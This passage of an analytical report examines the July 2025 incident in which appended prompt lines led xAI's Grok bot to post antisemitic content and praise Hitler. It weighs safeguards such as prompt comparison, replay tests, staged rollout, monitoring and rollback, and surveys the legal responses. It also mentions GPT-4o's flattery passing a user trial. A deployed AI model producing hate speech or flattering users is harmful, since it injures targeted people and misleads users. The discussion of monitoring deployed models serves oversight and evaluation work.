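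Anthropic had tested the prompt line for several weeks without finding a problem. After users complained, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. Such a small drop is hard to detect. If it meant solving 67% of tasks instead of 70%, a tester comparing two separate sets of tasks would need nearly 3,800 tasks in each for an 80% chance of finding it.

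InfoQ (2026) added that staff had been using different builds from the public's. It also reported that a user, Stella Laurenzo, examined 6,852 of her session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her findings, but her records showed a change that the company's own tests had missed.

Anthropic has since promised a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continued ablations, and tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It also promised that more of its staff would use the public build. These rules for instructions are stricter than those xAI has announced, although Anthropic's fault did far less harm than xAI's.

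### Five safeguards applied to July

xAI could have logged the assembled prompt, meaning the complete text its software sends to the model for each answer. Comparing the fixed parts of that text with the version staff had approved would have exposed the appended lines on the first answer after 11 PM, without anyone having to decide whether an answer was antisemitic. The check would need to come right before the model, since code further along could still add text. It would also need to know which parts of the template may vary, or it would raise an alarm at every new thread.

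A log of the bot's answers would be cheap to store. At 20 kilobytes per answer, a generous guess, the late-August traffic would fill about 12 gigabytes a day. The bot's threads are public, which reduces the privacy problem, though a log would keep posts that people had since deleted. Exact labels also have a precedent. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed.

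Logging alone, without any comparison, would not have stopped the posts, but it would have shortened the search for their cause. *Context Scaling* recommends tracing each harmful decision to the search result, memory or update that preceded it. With such a record, investigators could check whether Grok had found far-right posts about Cindy Steinberg before it answered "Who is this lady?"

Regression tests on replayed threads would probably have caught the fault before release if xAI had run them on the updated software. Such a test needs very little computing, since 300 answers is about 40 seconds of the bot's late-August traffic. Choosing the threads, judging the answers and dealing with false alarms are greater burdens. If a bot without the fault fails on one hostile thread in 1,000, a rule that blocks an update for any failure in 300 answers will block about a quarter of harmless updates.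 Allowing one failure cuts that to 4%, but also lowers the chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of answers from 95% to 80%.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) found no principled way to set such thresholds or to know when a set of tests covers enough. In their small trial of Claude models, a piece of generated database code passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change by Anthropic, but ordinary variation between answers could also have caused the failure.

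The choice of threads matters as much, because a collection of hostile threads would have missed the neutral question about the woman in the video. *RADE* (2026) recommends using both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one, and counting how often the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. That count would have shown that Grok no longer refused to write about raping Will Stancil. As *RADE* acknowledges, it can't detect a change in content when both versions answer, as both would have done with "Who is this lady?"

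Releasing the update to a small share of users would have limited the harm even if testing had missed the problem. The lawmakers counted more than 100 uses of one neo-Nazi trope in an hour. If the update had been used in only 1% of threads, the same rate would have produced about one. Grok would also have had fewer of its own bad posts to find when it searched. xAI would have had to use the same version throughout each thread, because a bad answer from the updated version would become context for the next answer.

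The trial might not have revealed the fault. One bad post an hour is easy to miss, and GPT-4o passed a trial of this kind because users enjoyed its flattery. People trying to make Grok say outrageous things might have rated the altered version highly. Running two versions also takes extra work and delays each update by hours or days, and the users in the trial still get the faulty version.

Automatic alarms would have worked if they had checked what the bot wrote. Such alarms usually report crashes and slow responses, and there is no sign that the altered bot had either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a precedent from March 2023, when developers noticed a change in GPT-4's behavior about a week after it began, and no alarm had gone off. The better method is to track how often certain kinds of answer appear. If the phrase "every damn time" normally appeared twice an hour and then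 rose to 100 times an hour, the bot would produce it about eight times in five minutes, when a monitor would expect almost none.

It is hard to know what to count. To catch an antisemitic phrase, xAI would have had to list it beforehand or use another model to judge every answer, which costs money at 26,000 answers an hour. A count of answers containing "Hitler" would also rise whenever a documentary about him was popular. A count of refusals might have been more useful on 8 July, since it doesn't depend on the subject, but the Steinberg answers wouldn't have changed it.

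Fast reversal needs one of the other safeguards to trigger it. On 8 July xAI took at least three hours to switch the bot off after noticing the posts. If staff had suspected the previous night's update, they could have undone it and looked for the reason later. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which is mainly about robots, argues that any new component should go into service provisionally, with a way to reverse the change ready, because tests beforehand are always incomplete. Being able to reverse a change means storing old versions and checking that they still run. Old versions aren't necessarily safe, because the lines that caused the trouble in July were old ones.

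Reversing a change also can't retract what the bot has already published. Of the five, comparing the live prompt with the approved one looks like the best choice for July, because it takes little effort and would have worked within minutes. It would not have helped with GPT-4o, where the prompt was not the cause.

### A software fault, or a limit of model evaluation

xAI's own view was that July was an ordinary bug. A good deal supports this. The fault began at a known time with a known update, xAI published a cause within four days, and the flood did not return after the repair. The remedies are mostly things software engineers have done for years. When OpenAI published its longer explanation of GPT-4o, Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". On this reading, xAI needed better control over its releases, and nobody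 should blame an evaluation of the model for missing a mistake in other software.

The opposing view is that the July incident proved how little a model evaluation guarantees. People usually read safety scores to learn about the service they will use, but those scores can stop applying as soon as a company edits a few lines of instructions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which kept the same name through an update and its withdrawal. Researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still held. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that answers vary with the use of search and between the API and the website, and recommends testing the deployed service as well as the API.

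The July posts alone don't prove that a fault can get past a developer's tests. xAI had published no model card for Grok 3, its current model at the time, so the posts didn't contradict a published result, and the model may also have done badly in private tests. GPT-4o and Claude Code are better evidence, because in both cases the developer described its tests and explained how a fault got past them.

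Interpreting the incident as a bug also has a weakness. Engineers can usually see why a faulty line of code failed once they find it, but the eleven lines look harmless, so even a reviewer who had seen them all on 7 July might have approved them.

The two views differ most on who should do more work. If the July incident was only a bug, developers should test their updates, and evaluators can continue as before. If it exposed a limit in model evaluation, evaluators also need to try a range of bad instructions and report how much the results change, as xAI later did for Grok 4.20.

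A company that changes its prompts several times a week can't realistically rerun every test after each edit. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a developer disclose or retest a change when it adds a capability, measurably shifts behavior or replaces an important component. The July update would have met the second condition, but xAI could have known that only by comparing the bot's answers before and after the update. It could make that comparison by replaying a few hundred threads after every change to the input, and run the full evaluation only when a change fails this shorter test.

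## July 2025 to December 2026: government responses and the rules on changed instructions

On Wednesday 9 July 2025, while xAI still had the @grok bot switched off, a court in Ankara ordered a block on some of its posts, about 50 according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Prosecutors said that in these posts, which were separate from the antisemitic ones, the bot had insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Such insults carry up to four years in prison in Turkey. A minister said the country had not banned Grok altogether but would do so if necessary.

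Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, called Turkey the first country to censor Grok. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) found that people in Turkey could still use it, and listed the order alongside Turkish blocks on news sites, an LGBTQ+ platform and sellers of mobile data plans. The court treated the posts as it might have treated a newspaper column, and nothing in the reports suggests that it asked why Grok had started writing them.

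On 9 July 2025, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, and requested an investigation of X. Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports that Gawkowski argued the harm was probably "by design" and cited the new instruction on politically incorrect claims. That was the only suspicious instruction anyone outside xAI could see at the time. Three days later, xAI blamed eleven other lines of instructions, which it said nobody had meant to use. Gawkowski's argument still applies to the instruction he cited, which xAI added on purpose, but that instruction alone probably didn't cause the antisemitic posts.

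### Two letters from Congress

The office of Representative Josh Gottheimer announced the House letter to Musk as a letter of "today, July 11", but Jewish Insider and Wendling (2025), in *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism*, say the members wrote it on Thursday, 10 July. The members probably sent it on the 10th and publicized it on the 11th. Gottheimer's list of signers also has one more name than Jewish Insider's, Jared Moskowitz of Florida, who may have joined overnight.

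The House members based their first question on Grok's statement to users that "Elon's recent tweaks" had loosened its filters. They asked what xAI had changed in its "model parameters, training data, fine-tuning, or moderation systems" for the improvement Musk announced on 4 July. They did not list the system prompt or the code that assembles the input, where xAI located the fault two days after they asked.

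In her August reply, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, denied any change to the first three items on the list "in this incident". By her account, the incident began with an update on 7 July, but the members had asked about Musk's improvement of 4 July. In the passages Jewish Insider published, she does not say what that improvement was. Wendling reports that Musk had not publicly answered the letter by 14 July, when he posted laughing emojis to a user who planned to have Grok play MechaHitler again.

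Senators Jacky Rosen and James Lankford led a second letter, dated 21 July and signed by fourteen senators and two House members. Axios' *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language* reports that they sent it the next day. The signed letter asks for a reply by 11 August, but a press release, Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok’s Blatant Antisemitic Language on X* (2025), gives the deadline as 8 August.

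The senators asked mainly about testing before release. They seem to have received no public reply. Lim addressed the letter to the House group, but parts of it are relevant to the senators' questions.

| What the senators asked | What Lim told the House members |
|---|---|
| How does xAI reduce the risk of hate speech, and does it screen antisemitic material or other bias out of its training data? | xAI has safeguards before release and monitors afterwards. Nothing on training data |
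| Which safety tests does xAI complete before it updates Grok? | "Extensive evaluations", without naming any |
| Do any of them check for antisemitism, or for promoting violence against Jews? | No answer |
| Will xAI release a version, such as a "conspiracy" Grok, in which antisemitism is a feature? | xAI regards harmful biases as failures, never as features |
| Did xAI follow a different process for the update of 14 May, and what checks did it add afterwards? | No answer on May |
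| Did it follow a different process for the update of 4 July? | The fault "deviated sharply" from xAI's usual processes. Nothing on 4 July |
| Did tests before either update show signs of antisemitism, and if so, why did xAI go ahead? | No answer |

Lim's remark about features and failures is so close to the senators' wording that she may have been working from their letter, in which case she answered its easiest question.

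The senators asked about 14 May and 4 July, but not specifically about the update of 7 July, which xAI had blamed nine days before they wrote. xAI could have answered the questions in the last three rows truthfully and in full without saying how, or whether, it had tested that update. Only the general question about tests before updates covered it.

### Buying Grok for the government

The Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in the week after the posts. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* describes a letter of objection from a group of Jewish House Democrats. They asked whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the military's version of Grok, what would prevent unauthorized changes to it, and whether the department had audited the system for faults like July's. These questions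 fit xAI's explanation better than either letter to Musk did, because they concern who can change the product after the customer has accepted it.

Civilian agencies hesitated longer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government, had met xAI on 4 June and was apparently preparing a deal. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report, based on people with knowledge of the talks, that the plan collapsed because of the antisemitic posts. A GSA spokesperson told FedScoop only that a model's absence from the agency's listings was not a final decision. OpenAI and Anthropic got their agreements with the GSA that August.

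xAI got one on 25 September. Agencies can buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast until March 2027 for 42 cents, against the $1 a year that OpenAI charges, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reports. A price that low is plainly no measure of what the contract is worth to either side.

GSA did more checking than most buyers would. In FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, an official said that the agency's AI safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported problems, and looked for their root cause. GSA then decided that Grok 4 met its guidelines. The official did not say whether the team had managed to reproduce the posts, or whether it had put the eleven old lines into the input. If xAI's account is right, Grok would be expected to behave well without those lines, so a good result would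 reveal little about July, but it would still matter to an agency that planned to use Grok with ordinary instructions.

GSA also said it was monitoring the models continuously. That is the more useful promise because the purchase lasts 18 months, and xAI can change a model's instructions at any time during that period.

The consumer group Public Citizen wanted the deal reversed. In *GSA’s Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks*, it argued that guidance from the White House budget office requires agencies to stop using unsafe AI systems, and that Grok's record of racist and false answers makes it unsafe. The argument is strongest if one counts everything Grok had ever posted, but weaker if the fault in July lay in software that federal customers don't use, as xAI said.

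Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a different objection that month, citing reports that xAI had been a late addition to the Pentagon's list and that nobody had considered it for such contracts before March 2025 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, 2025). She asked what work xAI would do, how its contract differed from those of the other AI companies, and who would answer for any failures.

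In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at SpaceX that Grok would operate alongside Google's AI system inside the department's network. Six Democratic senators wrote to him on 9 February, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff (2026). They asked whether the department had reviewed the antisemitic posts before the announcement, whether it had compared Grok with rival systems, and whether SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, could see what military users typed. They asked for answers by 2 March.

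An executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor can show what ideological judgments it has built into a model by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. But the order treats the prompt as something to inspect at the time of purchase, and requires no test or notice when the vendor later changes it.

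### The Digital Services Act: rules for the platform

Only one of the main laws that might cover a changed instruction, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), applied to X when the posts appeared. The DSA requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create, including the spread of illegal content. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

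Article 34 requires an assessment every year, and also before a platform deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Letting any user bring a chatbot into a public argument, as X did in March 2025, looks like such a functionality. Adding eleven lines to the chatbot's input is harder to call a new functionality, because users could do the same things as the day before. The Commission could argue that the lines turned the chatbot into a different service, but the more natural reading would favor X.

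The yearly duty fits better. It covers risks from a service's "design or functioning" and from related systems, and Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithms among the ways to reduce them. If X had assessed the bot seriously in the spring of 2025, it would have had to consider the events of 14 May, when one altered instruction affected the bot's replies in unrelated threads across the site. The law would then have required a proportionate safeguard, but not a test of each new line of the instructions.

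X seems to have done no such assessment. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X therefore had to include it whichever company formally runs it.

The Commission was slow to take up Poland's complaint. On 19 September 2025, ten weeks after Gawkowski's letter, it sent X a request for information that included questions about the bot's antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. In early January 2026 it confirmed that X had replied to a request about Holocaust denial, according to CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*.

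The European Commission opened a formal case against X on 26 January 2026, after the scandal over Grok undressing people in photographs. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the central question is whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them, and whether it sent the Commission a report. PPC Land lists Articles 34 and 35 of the Act among those X may have broken. Sexual images are the Commission's main example of harm, but the case covers illegal content generally, so it could in principle include the July 2025 posts. EUbusiness' *Brussels orders probe into X over Grok sexual images* (2026) notes that opening a case does not prejudge the result. Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December 2026.

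A decision that X should have assessed Grok before launch would settle whether a platform can leave its chatbot out of its reports, but it might leave open how large a later change must be before the platform has to repeat the assessment.

### The AI Act: rules for the model

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 25 days after the posts. For models already on the market by then, including Grok 3 and Grok 4, developers have until August 2027 to comply. It is therefore more useful to ask how the duties would apply if the same update went out today on a newer Grok model.

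The Act defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change to an AI system after release that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. An accidental set of instructions seems to fit, but the definition applies through the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or students. A chatbot that answers posts on a social network isn't normally classed as high-risk.

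The Act distinguishes a model from the system built around it, and its duties for general-purpose models apply to the model. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, and reduce systemic risks. They must also keep technical documents up to date, including a description of how "software components build or feed into each other". That description would cover xAI's upstream code path, but probably not the text the path adds on a given night. The documents go to regulators on request, so the public would not see either.

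Under the Commission's guidelines on these duties, a company that alters another company's model becomes responsible for the result if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A new system prompt requires no training, so it does not meet this threshold.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the Act's requirements. Independent experts finished it on 10 July 2025, two days after the posts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation. It therefore has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

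The chapter xAI signed comes closer to covering changed instructions than the Act does. For each model, a signatory writes a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update it if the signatory has reason to think that justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include a serious incident and a material change in how the model is built into other systems. If the company makes a deliberate change that calls for an update, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

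xAI's two accounts differ on whether the change was deliberate. If it was an "unintended update," as Lim said, the requirement to report first would not have applied. The July statement implies that someone released the update on purpose but had no reason to think it required a new report. The code would not have stopped the update at 11 PM in either case.

Every signatory must examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. The company has to examine antisemitic replies only if it identifies them as a systemic risk itself, for example to fundamental rights.

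The duty to report serious incidents might have applied afterwards. The Act's definition includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A regulator could plausibly argue that the last part applies when a company's own service publicly praises Hitler and recommends camps. The company could reply that the posts broke national laws on incitement but no such EU obligation.

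Under the code, xAI would have had 15 days to send a first report, and it published its explanation in four. It would have had to add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that produced the bad answers and any safeguards that failed. xAI has never published the complete input, so this analysis would have given at least the regulator useful new information.

### California, New York and the White House

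California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, which are trained with a very large amount of computing power, to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but the largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

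So xAI could write a rule that covers major changes of instructions, but nothing requires it to. Because the statute is about versions of a model, a company that left its weights unchanged can easily argue that new instructions don't make a new version.

SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. It lists four kinds:

- tampering with a model's weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury
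- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk

None of these happened on 8 July. A chatbot could praise Hitler in every reply for a month without meeting any of them.

New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California gives them 15 days. The text that legislators passed in June 2025, a month before the posts, counted a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident, but only if it was evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The July failure fits the quoted words fairly well, but a few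 lines of instructions about tone on a social network would be poor evidence of such a risk.

Both states wrote their laws to address catastrophes rather than hate speech, so the two best-known American laws on advanced AI would have required nothing of xAI before, during or after those 16 hours.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including xAI's owner SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums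 up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

The accord is legally the weakest of these instruments, but its subject may be the closest to what went wrong. Auditors of company accounts already examine how a firm controls changes to its financial software. They pick some changes from the past year and ask who approved each one, who tested it, and whether the approved version is the one that went live. The same checks on the @grok bot might have found old instructions still in the code, or a way to alter the model's input without a test. Whether the accord leads to such checks depends on the scope of the audits. If they cover only the training and security of models, an auditor could approve xAI's controls without looking at any prompts.

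### Whether the law should cover a changed line

People who want the law to cover changes to instructions can point out that the instructions did more to determine what Grok told the public that week than anything described in a model card. A law that applies only to new or retrained models is also easy to avoid. A developer that wanted its chatbot to favor a candidate might have to publish a report if it retrained the model, but it could add a sentence to the prompt without publishing anything. xAI's owner had spent several hours that July trying to shift Grok's politics through the system prompt.

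The direct cost of reporting is modest for a large company. Suppose, to use invented figures, a developer has five products, edits each one's prompt twice a week, and spends ten hours on the paperwork for every edit. That makes 520 filings and 5,200 hours a year, or about three people's work. xAI could easily absorb this, but it would be a serious burden for a startup with ten employees. The regulator would also receive thousands of filings about changes as minor as edits to bullet points.

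Delay is the more serious drawback of required testing. On the evening of 8 July, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the public prompt, and a week later it added instructions that stopped Grok 4 from giving its surname as Hitler. If the law had required three days of tests before any change to a released product's instructions, xAI would have had to leave the bad text in place or switch the product off during the tests. Any workable rule would need an exception for urgent repairs, and companies would be tempted to call many edits urgent.

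Another weakness of a rule that takes effect when a company changes its instructions is that the company may not know they have changed. xAI says nobody there knew. A duty to check the live prompt against an approved version would not depend on anyone noticing a change, and the company could still change the text as often as it liked.

Gawkowski told a Polish radio station that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence" (Wlodarczak-Semczuk, 2025, *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments*). But people at xAI wrote the bot's instructions, and in the United States a newspaper's instructions to its writers are clearly protected speech. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican who led the House letter with two Democrats, said in Wendling's paper that the First Amendment may protect hate speech, and that private companies should restrict it themselves.

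American courts might also object to compulsory publication. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. The judges thought those requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to speak on controversial subjects. A law that made xAI publish and explain its instructions on race or politics could fail for the same reason. The constitutional objection is to compulsion, so it would apply even though xAI already posts its prompts voluntarily and the practical burden would be small.

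A government with the power to punish a chatbot for offensive answers can use it against answers that insult the president, as the Ankara court in Turkey did within a day.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this by requiring a confidential incident report whenever a company switches off a public chatbot because of what it has written, or deletes its answers in bulk. xAI did both on 8 July. The report would cover the chatbot's complete input, the last change to it and the tests run beforehand. Because the trigger would be the company's own action, no official would have to decide which posts were hateful. One real drawback is that some companies might leave a faulty chatbot running to avoid the paperwork, though on 8 July pressure from users and the press would probably have made xAI act anyway.
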